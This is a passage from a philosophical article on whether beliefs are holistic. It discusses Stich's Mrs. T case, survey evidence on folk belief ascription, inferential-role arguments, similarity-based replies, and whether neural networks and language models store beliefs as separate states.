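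Another possible explanation is that Mrs. T believes only that the sentence "McKinley was assassinated" is true, without knowing what it means. That would be enough for her to press the red button. Similarly, someone who knows no Finnish could learn from a trusted friend that a certain Finnish sentence is true, and press the button with that sentence printed on it, without having the belief that the sentence expresses. If Mrs. T is like this, she has lost her old belief, as we would ordinarily judge, and her behaviour with the buttons is no evidence against that judgement.

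Aydede thinks, more generally, that Stich made a major mistake in drawing conclusions about beliefs from an account of how people ascribe them. Whether people call a man tall depends on whom they compare him with, but his height does not. Similarly, the state in Mrs. T's head might have kept the same content, even though "believes that McKinley was assassinated" became a less and less helpful way to describe her as she lost her other beliefs.

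Stich would reject the comparison with height. He denied that the everyday concept of belief includes "the content" of a belief apart from the ways people describe it. When philosophers asked him what Mrs. T's or Paul's belief really was, he said the question made no sense until someone defined the term. If he is right, the everyday concept is holistic only in that how people ascribe a belief depends on the surrounding beliefs. If beliefs do have contents of their own, as most of his opponents think, his cases show much less, and anyone who thinks content itself is holistic needs a separate argument from a theory of content.

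### Does Stich's alternative avoid the problem?

Stich thought that beliefs, so understood, were useless to science, because whether two people shared one would depend on who was asking and why. He proposed a syntactic theory of mind instead. A psychologist would match each of a person's brain states with a formula, so that the causal relations among the states corresponded to the formal relations among the formulas. The psychologist would not need to say what the formulas meant. Two people's states would get the same formula if the states had the same narrow causal pattern. In his 1991 essay *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, Stich called this way of classifying states "fat syntax", because it takes account of their links to stimuli and behaviour as well as to one another. Mrs. T's state would keep its formula throughout her illness, and the psychologist could explain her conclusion about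 Ohio by the same law that applies to everyone else.

Aydede argues that this theory has the same problem with surrounding beliefs. The law that covers the conclusion about Ohio is modus ponens, which applies to every formula alike. If all the laws were like this, any state could lead to any other through some conditional, and nothing would distinguish the state for "McKinley was assassinated" from the state for "McKinley was elected". Aydede notes that Stich himself had used this point against theories that define content by inferential role, complaining that infinitely many paths of inference lead to and from every belief.

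The psychologist needs more specific laws to tell such states apart. For example, a person who acquires the state for "someone has been assassinated" will typically acquire the state for "someone is dead". But Mrs. T no longer obeys this law, since she cannot say whether McKinley is dead. Aydede considers two ways healthy people might come to obey it. They may also store the sentence "assassinated people are dead", in which case the classification of one state depends on which others the person has. Or they may have a special rule taking them directly from the first state to the second, in which case Mrs. T has lost the rule. Either way, the theory can no longer identify her state.

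Stich might answer that her state still makes her say "McKinley was assassinated", and that this link to behaviour identifies it. But he also wanted to put the states of people who speak different languages in the same class, and those people would say different words. Aydede thinks links to stimuli and behaviour could identify, at best, a small group of states closely tied to observation.

Aydede claims only that if Stich's complaints about belief are good, they apply equally to the syntactic theory. But his argument also changes what one should say about Mrs. T. Stich assumed that her state had lost none of its causal potential. It has kept the ability to combine with any conditional, but every belief has that ability, so it cannot make her state the belief that McKinley was assassinated. Without help, she can no longer make the inferences that might have done so, such as the one from his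 assassination to his death. Similarity in causal pattern is therefore not independent of similarity in surrounding beliefs, since people whose beliefs differ greatly will also differ in the specific inferences they are ready to draw.

### What do ordinary people say?

Stich questioned people informally and gave no figures. Hewson, in *Empirical Evidence Regarding the Folk Psychological Concept of Belief* (1994), tested one of his cases properly, though it was a case about reference. Tom, a present-day young man, has heard a few things about President Eisenhower, always under the name "Ike". Dick, a young man in Victorian England, has heard the same few things about a fictional public figure, Reginald Angell-James, also called "Ike". Each tells a friend that Ike "was some kind of politician who played golf a lot". The narrow causal account implies that their beliefs are the same. Stich reported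 that most people he asked were at first inclined to say that the beliefs differed, though one noted psychologist disagreed.

Hewson put the question to 150 people, of whom 15 were psychology undergraduates and 135 had answered an international appeal by email. Each read one version of the Ike story and one version of a story about identical twins, Sam and Jim. In the first version of the twins story, Sara knows both brothers and tells them apart by their clothes. She sees Jim in a suit and thinks Sam is walking past her window. Jane sees Sam and thinks the same. In the second version, the woman who sees Sam has never met him and knows Jim by the name "Sam". In half the questionnaires, Hewson also asked readers to imagine that they were scientists who wanted to predict the characters' behaviour.

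| Story | Readers asked to predict behaviour? | Same belief | Different beliefs | Unclear answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ike, stressing differences between the two men (Stich's version) | No | 40% | 37% | 23% |
| Ike, stressing differences | Yes | 39% | 26% | 35% |
| Ike, stressing similarities | No | 41% | 22% | 37% |
| Ike, stressing similarities | Yes | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Twins, both women know Sam | No | 69% | 14% | 17% |
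| Twins, both women know Sam | Yes | 67% | 11% | 22% |
| Twins, one woman knows Jim as "Sam" | No | 44% | 40% | 16% |
| Twins, one woman knows Jim as "Sam" | Yes | 34% | 32% | 34% |

People were almost evenly divided on Stich's own version of the Ike story. This is a reason for caution about his report on Mrs. T, which also came from informal questioning, although he described the verdict there as much clearer. Hewson varied three things, and only the women's past use of the name "Sam" had a statistically significant effect by itself.

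The results only weakly support Hewson's conclusion that people favour a narrow account of belief. In five of the eight conditions, no answer was significantly more common than the others. Two of the remaining three used the first version of the twins story, where Hewson counts Sara's belief as being about Jim because he is the man she sees. But it is at least as natural to say that Sara has a false belief about Sam. If so, both women's beliefs are about Sam, and even people who cared about reference had good reason to call the beliefs the same. When the name "Sam" stood for different men, far fewer people called the beliefs the same.

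These percentages don't measure holism, because Stich deliberately gave Tom and Dick matching beliefs about their two Ikes so that only reference would differ. The reasons people wrote down are more relevant. Many who said the beliefs were different explained that Tom and Dick would have different related beliefs, such as about golf, because they came from such different cultures. A substantial proportion said they could not answer without knowing more about the two men's other beliefs. Hewson saw this as something like a holistic attitude to belief, but did not report how many people gave each reason.

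A direct test would keep reference fixed and vary the surrounding beliefs. Researchers could describe Mrs. T at several stages of her illness to different groups and ask each whether she still believes that McKinley was assassinated. In one set of descriptions she would forget about death and killing, and in another she would forget just as much about cooking and geography. If only the first set changed people's answers, the everyday concept of belief would be closer to molecularism than to holism.

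## Does wide inferential use make the content of each belief depend on all the others?

Stich's cases concern how people describe beliefs, so they leave open whether the contents themselves depend on the surrounding beliefs. Philosophers who think that they do usually start from a theory of what content is. The most common theory appeals to inferential role, the pattern of inferences that a state enters into. If inferential role fixes content, and almost any belief can combine with almost any other, holism can look unavoidable. The argument goes like this:

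1. A belief has its content because of its inferential role.
2. Inferences link each belief to almost every other.
3. No principled line separates the links that fix content from the rest.
4. So every link helps to fix content, and the content of each belief depends on almost all of the others.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates how quickly inferential links spread. "Squirrel" leads to "animal", "animal" to "koala", and "koala" to "Australia". People will also infer that a squirrel is not a building.

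Devitt (1995), in *A Critique of the Case for Semantic Holism*, states the holist's argument more briefly. Some of a thought's inferential properties constitute its meaning, and if some do then all do, so all do. Devitt and Fodor both find this conclusion absurd. Fodor agreed with the holists that if some inferential properties constitute meaning then all do, but held that none do. Devitt, a molecularist, thinks that some do and others don't.

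### Does inferential role fix content?

Some contents plainly seem to depend on inference. It is hard to see how Ani could believe that it is cold and wet without being ready to infer that it is cold. Block gives another reason to think that content depends on inference in *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, based on how students learn scientific terms. They learn "force", "mass" and "momentum" together, while learning to solve problems with them, rather than one at a time from definitions in words they already understand.

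Fodor thought that a mental symbol means *horse* because horses cause it. Bilgrami (1998), in *Reference and Naturalism*, uses a puzzle from Saul Kripke to argue that Fodor needs more than causes to explain meaning. Pierre grows up in Paris hearing about a pretty city called Londres. Later he moves to an ugly part of London without realizing it is the same city. He says "Londres est jolie" and "London is not pretty". If the content of his beliefs depended only on which things they were about, he would be contradicting himself, though his only failing is not knowing that both names refer to one city.

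Fodor answered that Pierre has two mental symbols for London, which differ in form much as two spellings do. Bilgrami replied with another of Kripke's cases, in which someone hears of Paderewski the pianist and Paderewski the politician and takes them for two men. This case involves only one name, so the only reason for Fodor to say that the person has two mental symbols is how the person reasons. For example, he does not infer that some politician plays the piano. Inferential role therefore determines how many symbols there are. Fodor could accept this and still deny that role affects what the symbols mean. But then the thoughts Pierre expresses with "London" and "Londres" do not differ in content, although the difference between them explains much of what he says and does.

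In *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* (1992), Fodor and the philosopher Ernest Lepore objected to treating inferential role as a second kind of content alongside reference. They asked what would stop a belief from having the inferential role of "4 is a prime number" but being true if and only if water is wet. Bilgrami answers that this is a danger only if reference is purely causal, as Fodor thought. On more traditional accounts, what people refer to depends partly on their intentions and on whether they make a fair number of the right inferences. A man who says he has arthritis in his thigh is still talking about arthritis, though he is wrong about where it occurs, but a man who thinks arthritis is a bunch of bullets is not talking about arthritis at all.

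Fodor and Lepore also argued that inferential roles do not combine as contents do. The content of "pet fish" comes from the contents of "pet" and "fish". People infer that a pet fish weighs less than three ounces, but they would not infer this about pets or fish in general. Block replied that the role of "pet" already includes the inference that a pet weighs less than three ounces if it is a fish. Leaving that inference out assumes that only some inferences count, which the holist denies.

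Bilgrami's cases make it plausible that some inferences matter to content, but they do not show that all inferences do. He also assumes without argument that giving up atomism leads to holism.

### Are promiscuous links the right kind?

Because beliefs are inferentially promiscuous, each belief seems to be linked to almost every other. But Aydede pointed out, against Stich's syntactic theory, that these links cannot distinguish one belief from another, because every belief can lead to the same conclusions when combined with suitable conditionals.

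A holist might reply that modus ponens requires different conditionals for different beliefs. Ani's belief that salmon are fish needs a conditional that begins "if salmon are fish", and her belief that it is Tuesday needs one that begins "if it is Tuesday". But this distinguishes the two beliefs only if we can already tell the conditionals apart by their content. Suppose we swapped "salmon are fish" and "it is Tuesday" everywhere in Ani's mind, including inside every conditional. Modus ponens would work as before, so the pattern of inferences it allows cannot determine which belief is which.

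Possible inferences also need not vary with what a person believes, as the case of Otto and Socrates showed. If possible inferences fix content, even one of Fodor's punctate minds could believe that salmon are fish, as long as it would reason in the right way if it acquired other beliefs.

Ludwig (1993), in *Is Content Holism Incoherent?*, makes a similar point about action. How a person acts on a belief depends on their other beliefs and desires, and there is no limit to how many could make a difference. But this is true of any system to which something could be added. This dependence does not restrict which beliefs a person can have at the same time, so it does not make the beliefs' contents depend on one another.

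Holists therefore need to appeal instead to the inferences a person is ready to make now, given everything else the person believes. These inferences vary from person to person. When a whale surfaces, Ani is ready to conclude that she is looking at a fish, and Sanjay is not. But Stich's claim was about possible inferences, and it gives no reason to think that content depends on the ones people are currently ready to make.

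### Which inferences count?

Molecularists traditionally said that content depends only on analytic inferences, which hold because of meaning alone. The standard example is the inference from "he is a bachelor" to "he is unmarried." The inference from "he is a bachelor" to "he dislikes commitment" also depends on what bachelors are like, so philosophers call it synthetic. Quine argued in 1951 that nobody had properly explained this distinction. For example, defining an analytic statement as one whose denial contradicts itself doesn't help, because the relevant notion of self-contradiction needs just as much explaining.

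The classification of whales shows why the distinction is hard to draw. People used to class whales as fish, and zoologists now class them as mammals. If Quine was right, there may be no fact about whether zoologists discovered something about whales or changed the meaning of "fish".

Even so, it would not follow that every inference helps determine a belief's content. Block calls that reasoning fallacious, since the lack of a sharp line between people who are bald and people who are not does not make everyone bald.

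Block also notes that Quine's argument creates a problem for holists. If only analytic inferences can fix content and there are no analytic inferences, then no inferences fix content. If instead all of a person's inferences are analytic, then Ani's inference from "this is a whale" to "this is a fish" holds because of what her words mean, and it is hard to see how she could be wrong about whales.

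To avoid this, Block denies that an inference must be analytic to help fix content. He makes this claim about narrow content, the part of content (if there is one) that depends only on what is inside a person's head. Two people who are exactly alike inside share all their narrow contents, even if the stuff called "water" is H2O where one lives and some other substance where the other lives. Block holds that narrow contents are not true or false by themselves, so they cannot be true because of meaning.

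But molecularists can also deny that only analytic inferences fix content. If an inference can fix content without being analytic, Quine's argument shows only that analyticity does not distinguish the inferences that fix content from the rest, and something else still might.

In *A Case for Semantic Localism*, a later chapter of the same book, Devitt rejects the claim that molecularists have no principled basis for choosing which inferences count toward meaning. He thinks the choice depends on why people ascribe meanings, which is to explain what others do and to learn about the world from what they say and think. If Sanjay knows that Ani believes there is salmon in the fridge, he can predict where she will look for dinner, and he can find some salmon himself. He can do both while knowing very few of her other opinions about salmon.

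This gives molecularists a reason to leave out most inferences. It may not give them a fixed list of the ones to keep, because people's purposes vary, as they did in Stich's story of Alice and Einstein's equation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers have become more hopeful about the analytic-synthetic distinction in recent decades, but that the distinction remains controversial.

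### Does every difference in belief change content?

Even if all the inferences Ani is ready to make help to fix the content of each of her beliefs, it does not follow that a change in one belief changes the content of the rest. A student's grade may depend on all twenty answers in an exam, but one more right answer often leaves the grade the same. Similarly, many different bodies of belief might give "salmon are fish" the same content.

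According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, arguments against atomism and molecularism show at most that what determines the meaning of one word is tied to what determines the meanings of the others. An argument for full holism must also show that any difference in what determines a word's meaning changes the meaning itself. This probably requires a detailed theory of how use gives words their meaning.

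To get from promiscuity to holism, holists therefore have to show that content depends on the inferences people are ready to make, that it depends on all of them, and that different patterns of inference always produce different contents. The fact that beliefs can combine freely supports none of these claims.

Block (1995), in *An Argument for Holism*, argues more directly that substantial changes in what people believe about something change the narrow content of their word for it. He imagines a country with two regions, where people speak English except for the word "grug", which means beer in one region and whiskey in the other. Bruce lives in the beer region and Walter in the whiskey region. At age ten, each knows only that grug is a brownish drink that makes grown-ups act funny, along with a few similar facts. They are exactly alike inside, so "grug" has the same narrow content for both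 of them.

By the age of twelve, both boys have learned about both drinks and both uses of the word. Bruce knows that grug in his region is cheap and comes in cans, and that grug in Walter's region is expensive and comes in litre bottles. Walter knows the same facts. The argument then has three steps:

- For Bruce, the beer word and the whiskey word differ in narrow content, just as "beer" and "whiskey" do for English speakers.
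- Bruce's whiskey word has the same narrow content as Walter's, because they believe the same things about whiskey.
- So Bruce's beer word differs in narrow content from Walter's whiskey word.

But these are the words each boy uses at home, and the words had the same narrow content when the boys were ten. The content of at least one must have changed, and since the boys' situations are symmetrical, the content of both must have. In between, the boys only learned some ordinary facts about drinks.

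The argument assumes that sameness of narrow content is the same relation between two people as within one person. The philosopher Hartry Field, who had devised a similar argument, rejected this assumption rather than accept the conclusion. Others may decide that narrow content does not exist, and Block allows for this response. A molecularist might say that the boys just learned the few facts that fix the meaning of "grug", but that is less convincing if the facts can be as trivial as the size of the container. However, the boys learned these facts about grug itself, and the argument gives no reason to think that learning something about trains would change the content of "grug".

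### Can people share beliefs or change their minds?

The main objection to strict holism is that it rules out ordinary things such as disagreeing and changing one's mind. If holism is true, Ani and Sanjay cannot really disagree about whales, because there is no single claim that she accepts and he rejects. Ani cannot change her mind either. If Sanjay's film convinces her that whales are not fish, what she now rejects is not quite what she used to believe, and all her other beliefs have changed content too.

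Holism would also create problems for reasoning and conversation. If Ani infers something new, accepting it changes what her words mean, so the terms in her conclusion no longer mean what they did in her premises. She could fully understand Sanjay only if they already agreed about everything, in which case he would have nothing to tell her.

Fodor and Lepore also argued that holism would rule out psychological laws, such as the law that believing one is in immediate danger releases adrenalin, because on strict holism no two people share that belief. Block replies that a good law need not mention particular contents. For example, for any goal and any action, someone who wants the goal and believes that the action is necessary for it will try to perform the action. The person's desire and belief must involve the same goal, but two people need not have the same goal. Block compares the claim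 about danger to the claim that large slippery rocks on mountaintops can damage cars below, which is true but not a law of physics. He concedes that any particular holistic state will be rare and brief, like the complete state of a computer's memory.

Holists have several ways to explain how people can share beliefs. They can say that content has two parts, and that only the part that explains behaviour is holistic. On this view, Ani and Sanjay can disagree because their words refer to the same animals, whatever else they associate with them. Bilgrami has proposed that only some beliefs matter in each conversation. If someone offers Ani sugar for her coffee, it matters that both believe sugar is sweet, but not what either believes about the sugar trade. His proposal works less well when people argue about the sugar trade, because the beliefs that matter are then the ones they do not share.

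Other holists base content on the inferences that a whole community accepts, or on those that people ought to make. Ani and Sanjay could then mean the same by "fish" even if one of them reasons badly about fish. But what a community accepts changes constantly, and the inferences people ought to make can depend on temporary facts. Someone who ought to infer today that gold is cheaper than platinum may have to stop inferring this when prices change, though "gold" will presumably still mean the same.

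Pessin (*In Defense of Conceptual Holism*, 1995) accepts that holism in principle has the problems Fodor and Lepore describe, but argues that it can avoid them in practice.

### Does strict holism contradict itself?

Ludwig thinks that strict holism is incoherent as well as implausible. He defines it as the view that a thinker has many beliefs, and that the content of each depends partly on the content of every other. Ordinarily, he says, two beliefs are different only if someone could have one without the other. For example, the belief that something is a giraffe differs from the belief that it is an animal, because a person can have the second without the first.

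On strict holism, however, Ani cannot lose one of her beliefs and keep any of the others, because the loss would change the content of them all. By Ludwig's test, her beliefs are therefore all one belief, which contradicts the claim that she has many.

A holist might reply that beliefs are like knots in a net, which are separate although each depends on the others for its position. Ludwig answers that we can count the knots without knowing what depends on what, but we cannot count beliefs without using their contents. He considers counting beliefs by their causes and effects instead, but thinks that any account of these that matched our ordinary idea of belief would lead back to using their contents.

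This answer is open to doubt. A magnet's north and south poles cannot exist without each other, but they count as two because they affect a compass needle differently. Similarly, Ani's belief that salmon are fish helps explain what she buys for dinner, and her belief that it is raining explains why she takes an umbrella. These different effects seem a good reason to count two beliefs, even if she could not have one without the other. Ludwig's test may be right for beliefs as people ordinarily think of them, but a holist is already revising that view.

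Ludwig criticizes the most extreme kind of holism, which he doubts anyone has seriously held. Milder versions allow Ani to lose some of her beliefs without changing the content of the others, so the contradiction does not arise for them.

### Is similarity enough?

Harman and Block both proposed asking how similar two people's meanings are instead of whether they are the same. On this view, when Ani changes her mind about whales, what she now rejects is very similar, but not identical, to what she used to believe.

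Suppose Ani and Sanjay each hold 20 beliefs about hydrogen and share 15 of them. Each has 5 beliefs that the other lacks, so together they hold 25 different beliefs. One simple measure of similarity is the number of shared beliefs divided by this total, which gives 15/25, or 0.6. If Ani then accepts one of Sanjay's 5 other beliefs, they share 16 of the 25, so this small change in belief raises the similarity only slightly, to 0.64.

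The result depends on the measure, however. If a chemist holds 200 beliefs about hydrogen, including all 20 of Ani's, the same formula gives 20/200, or 0.1, although the chemist agrees with everything Ani believes. The formula also gives equal weight to the beliefs that hydrogen is an element and that the Hindenburg contained hydrogen. Block admitted that nobody had made specific suggestions about what the dimensions of similarity are or how they relate to one another.

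One could also use similarity to decide when two people mean the same thing. The philosopher David Lewis suggested that a state need only fit most of a role. If three inferences are closely tied to the word "if", someone who makes any two of them might mean *if* by it. Two people could then disagree about one of the inferences and still share the meaning. But more than one meaning may fit a role defined so loosely.

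### What does it take to share a belief?

Fodor and Lepore object that the similarity reply relies on identity of content, which similarity was supposed to replace. The calculation started from the claim that Ani and Sanjay share 15 beliefs, one of which might be that hydrogen is a gas. But they share that belief only if "gas" has the same content for both of them, and on strict holism it does not, since they disagree about other things. If none of their beliefs have the same content, they share 0 out of 40, and the similarity is 0.

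Fodor later put this as a dilemma, which Goldstone and Rogosky (2002) quote in *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*. His example was two people who agree on some things about George Washington. If they literally share those beliefs, the holist still relies on sameness of content. If their beliefs are only similar, the holist has explained similarity by appealing to similarity.

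The problem remains if contents are positions in a space, as Paul Churchland proposed. Each dimension of the space stands for some property, and similar concepts lie close together. In *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, Fodor and Lepore (1999) imagine two people whose concepts of Nebraska are alike, except that one thinks Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara and the other has never heard of Guadalajara. One person's space has a dimension that the other's lacks, and Churchland's proposal gives no way to measure the distance between the two concepts. Fodor and Lepore also deny that methods for comparing the activity of two neural networks would help, since a dimension of neural activity is not a dimension of meaning.

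They also argue that similarity could not replace sameness even if someone could measure it. A landscape with a tiger in it may be very similar to the same landscape without one, but the difference matters to anyone standing there. Someone who wants a diamond and believes that a certain shop sells zircons has no reason to go there, however similar the stones are. This is a good objection to replacing sameness with similarity everywhere. But a strict holist can allow that one person's desire and belief at a given moment have exactly the same content. The holist needs similarity only to compare different people's beliefs, or one person's beliefs at different times. The second case still matters because people often decide something in the morning and act on it in the afternoon.

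Holists have offered several ways to compare beliefs without assuming that their contents are the same. The simplest is to match them by reference. Ani's and Sanjay's beliefs that hydrogen is a gas count as shared because both are about hydrogen and true in the same circumstances, even if their inferential roles differ. The figure of 15 is then legitimate. But matching by reference relies on an account of reference that is not holistic, and Fodor and Lepore ask why such an account should not explain the whole of content. If causes can make one symbol stand for red things, perhaps they can make another stand for dogs. Pierre's two beliefs about London, however, suggest that content includes more than reference.

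The psychologists Goldstone and Rogosky match one person's concepts with another's by comparing how each concept relates to others in the same mind. Suppose Joan thinks that mushrooms grow from spores, and John thinks that they grow from seeds. Goldstone and Rogosky's program, ABSURDIST, looks for the best way to pair Joan's concepts with John's, using only the similarities among her concepts and the similarities among his. This is like lining up two unlabelled maps of the same towns by comparing the distances between towns on each map. Simulations showed that these internal relations can be enough to find matches, and that adding information from outside the two systems makes the method considerably more successful.

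This answers the charge of circularity, since the program does not need to be given the matches in advance. But it does not show that matching concepts have the same content, and the best match may be a poor one. If John had no concept of mushrooms, the program might pair Joan's concept with his concept of toadstools or moss.

A holist could also start from perception. Ani's and Sanjay's concepts of lemons may be comparable because both are connected to similar experiences of yellow and sourness, and we may be able to compare those experiences without first comparing the rest of their beliefs. This approach looks promising for lemons but harder to apply to hydrogen, which nobody can see or smell.

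More recent work looks at how much meanings would actually change in a holistic system. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, discuss models that represent a word's meaning by the words that occur near it in a large body of text. In their toy example, the counts are as follows:

| Word | Near "paws" | Near "bark" | Near "wing" |
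|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 50 | 77 | 3 |
| cat | 48 | 4 | 2 |
| bird | 0 | 10 | 47 |

Each row can be treated as an arrow in three-dimensional space. The arrows for "dog" and "cat" point in fairly similar directions, but the arrows for "cat" and "bird" do not. A common measure of this similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 when they point in exactly the same direction. The cosine is about 0.61 for "dog" and "cat" and 0.06 for "cat" and "bird".

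Grindrod and colleagues distinguish absolute instability in such a model, where words change position, from differential instability, where the distances between words change relative to one another. If the text doubled in length and people went on using words in the same way, all the counts would double and every word would move, but "cat" would still be much closer in direction to "dog" than to "bird". Grindrod and colleagues argue that only differential instability matters for communication. They built two small language models and observed how they changed as the amount of text grew. They argue that a word resists change roughly in proportion to how frequently and consistently people use it, so a holistic system need not be chaotic.

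This approach also avoids assuming shared contents at the start, because researchers can match the word "paws" in two texts by its spelling. But it concerns the meanings of words, and measuring similarity between beliefs would require much more. A simple count of nearby words gives similar results for a text that repeatedly says "whales are fish" and one that repeatedly says "whales are not fish". This similarity helps explain how Ani and Sanjay can mean similar things by "whale" while disagreeing, but the count doesn't capture what they disagree about.

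## Can a neural network hold each belief as a separate state?

Even if holism about content is false, a mind might store its beliefs in a way that mixes them all together. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that some artificial neural networks store information this way. They concluded that if human memory does too, people have no beliefs.

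### Propositional modularity

The argument relies on an assumption that Ramsey and colleagues find in everyday talk about the mind. They call it propositional modularity, which is unrelated to Fodor's modules. On this assumption, each belief has content, a person can gain or lose it separately from other beliefs, and it can contribute to one inference or action but not another.

For example, Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. He could not have had that belief without many others about cars and keys, so the assumption allows for some dependence among beliefs. But once he has this background, he can gain or lose the belief by itself. Egan (1995) points out in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* that this is slightly too strong, because if Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also stops believing that he unplugged something.

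People make the same assumption about inference. Inspector Clouseau hears the butler say that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, so he concludes that the butler is lying. He may have relied on his belief about the hotel, the one about the train, or both, and people assume there is a fact about which he used. Stich's 1978 account of inference seems to need this assumption too. Ani uses her belief about salmon, and not her belief about the train times, to work out that her brother owes her ten euros.

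Many older computer models of memory fit the assumption that each belief is a separate state. In a semantic network, each proposition has its own node, linked to the concepts involved, and a programmer can delete one node without changing the rest.

### Sixteen propositions in one network

A neural network consists of simple, connected units. Each unit computes a number, its activation, from the activations of the units feeding into it. The weight of a connection determines how strongly one unit affects the next. A unit may also have a bias, a number it uses in its calculation regardless of its inputs. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network gives the right outputs.

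Ramsey and colleagues built Network A with 16 input units, 4 "hidden" units in the middle and 1 output unit. They trained it to judge 16 propositions, 10 true and 6 false. The first eight digits of each input stood for an animal and the last eight for a property, as in these examples:

| Proposition | Input | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 00001111 | 1 (true) |
| Fish have gills | 11110000 00000011 | 1 (true) |
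| Cats have gills | 11001100 00000011 | 0 (false) |
| Fish have eggs (Network B only) | 11110000 11001000 | 1 (true) |

Training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. If each unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the network has 68 weights and 5 biases, so it stores everything it has learned in 73 numbers.

Network A also gave correct answers for two propositions it was not trained on, "cats have legs" (true) and "cats have scales" (false). The codes for dogs, cats and fish all differ from one another in four digits, so the code for cats is no closer to the code for dogs than to the code for fish. The network presumably learned from the other propositions that cats are more like dogs.

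No part of Network A stores the proposition that dogs have fur. Many weights, biases and hidden units contribute to its answer about any proposition, and each of them also affects its answers about many others. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether such a network used a particular belief to reach an answer, as people ask about Clouseau. For example, nobody could say whether Network A used the information that dogs have legs when it judged that cats have legs.

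They then trained Network B the same way on the same propositions plus one more, that fish have eggs. The two networks differed in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the extra proposition. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because two networks trained on the same propositions from different random starting weights usually differ widely too.

In everyday psychology, we can generalize about the people who believe that dogs have fur. Both networks contain this information, as would countless others with slightly different training, but Ramsey and colleagues also concluded that these networks have nothing in common that a theory of weights and units could describe.

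Ramsey and colleagues concluded that there are no beliefs if two conditions hold. The first is that the best theory of human memory is a network that spreads its information widely and whose hidden units stand for nothing in particular. The second is that this is a theory of the mind itself, and not just of how the brain carries out some other process. Nothing in the mind would then be enough like a belief to be one, just as nothing in nature turned out to be caloric, the fluid that scientists once identified with heat. Ramsey and colleagues did not say whether memory meets these conditions. They expected that critics of neural networks, such as Fodor, might welcome the argument as a reason to reject such theories.

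They also admitted that their networks were toy models. Network A's inputs cannot express a conditional, so nothing it stores could combine with "if dogs have fur, they need brushing" to produce a new conclusion. Its information would therefore fail Stich's 1978 test for belief even if the network stored each proposition separately. The argument threatens belief only if a network can reason roughly as people do and still mix its information together.

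### Could the separate states be hidden?

A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, but someone who understood the system could still erase that sentence and leave the others intact. Neural networks may keep propositions separate in a similarly hidden way. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that discovering this would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought it was up to their critics to show it.

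Some critics looked for the separate states in the network's activations. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and other propositions produce other patterns. But a pattern lasts only while the network is processing its input, whereas people believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it. Other critics therefore identified the belief with the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues replied that these dispositions all depend on the same weights, so one cannot be active while another is inactive.

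Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, offered a counterexample to Ramsey and colleagues, whom they took to assume that when the units and connections behind one representation are active, every representation that shares them is active too. According to Egan, Forster and Saidel's very simple network spreads its representations across many parts, yet one can add or delete a single representation. A defender of Ramsey and colleagues' argument can answer that whatever acts separately in this network is not really spread out.

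The philosopher Andy Clark suggested that we can identify the beliefs that led to an action or conclusion by asking what would have happened without them. Someone who sees a car crash and phones for help would not have phoned if they hadn't believed there had been a crash, but would still have phoned if they hadn't believed that cats have fur. Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist?*, replied that this test can miss a belief the person used if they had another route to the same conclusion. Suppose Clouseau relied only on his belief about the train. Without it, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and still decided that the butler was lying.

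Researchers can partly avoid this problem with an artificial network. They can record its activations during one run, then repeat the run with one state removed and the others held at their recorded values. If Clouseau were such a network, they could remove his belief about the train and keep his belief about the hotel as inactive as it was in the first run. But they would first need to know which activations carry which belief.

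### Does belief require separate storage?

Egan argues that even if no separate part of the network stores a belief, it doesn't follow that the belief causes nothing. Geneticists say that a gene causes sickle-cell anaemia, although the gene's complicated chemical structure may have no special importance in biochemistry. Similarly, a belief could be a single cause in psychology even if no theory of weights and units picks it out. Egan thinks that everyday psychology includes no claim about how the mind stores beliefs, so no discovery about storage could refute it.

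Ramsey and colleagues took much of their picture of neural networks from Smolensky's *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), which interprets the numbers in a network as fine-grained features below the level of the concepts people consciously use. They report that Smolensky compared network models to quantum mechanics and traditional models of the mind to classical mechanics. Egan notes that quantum physics does not rule out tables and chairs. Ramsey and colleagues thought the theory of caloric was a better comparison.

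If beliefs exist at a higher level of description, we should be able to check that the description fits the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines causal abstraction, a current method researchers use to judge whether a network carries out a higher-level algorithm. The network counts as doing so if some function maps one onto the other. Most researchers use only linear functions, which do little more than add up weighted activations. This restriction matters because a sufficiently complicated function could do most of the computation itself, and researchers using it might identify separate beliefs in a network that had none.

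Clark later went further and denied that everyday psychology needs beliefs to be straightforward causes. He followed Daniel Dennett, for whom a believer is anything whose behaviour people can reliably predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it. Clark added that a believer must be able to notice its own mistakes in applying a concept, and must have conscious experiences. In *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, Stich (1994) objected that members of his family would insist that his cat has beliefs, though it surely could not notice such mistakes. He also complained that philosophers, himself included, kept making claims about what ordinary people think without doing any experiments.

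By then, Stich had come to doubt that such arguments could show that beliefs don't exist. Astronomers before Copernicus were badly wrong about the planets, but the planets existed. Even if everyday psychology is badly wrong about beliefs, the word "belief" may still refer to something. In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich argued that people's intuitions about reference probably don't settle whether the terms of a largely false theory refer to anything.

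### Where do language models keep facts?

Language models are much larger neural networks, and researchers with access to one can inspect and alter every number in it. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that a model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers. Successive layers revise these numbers using the surrounding text, until the model can predict what comes next. As in Network A, the weights persist while the activations are temporary.

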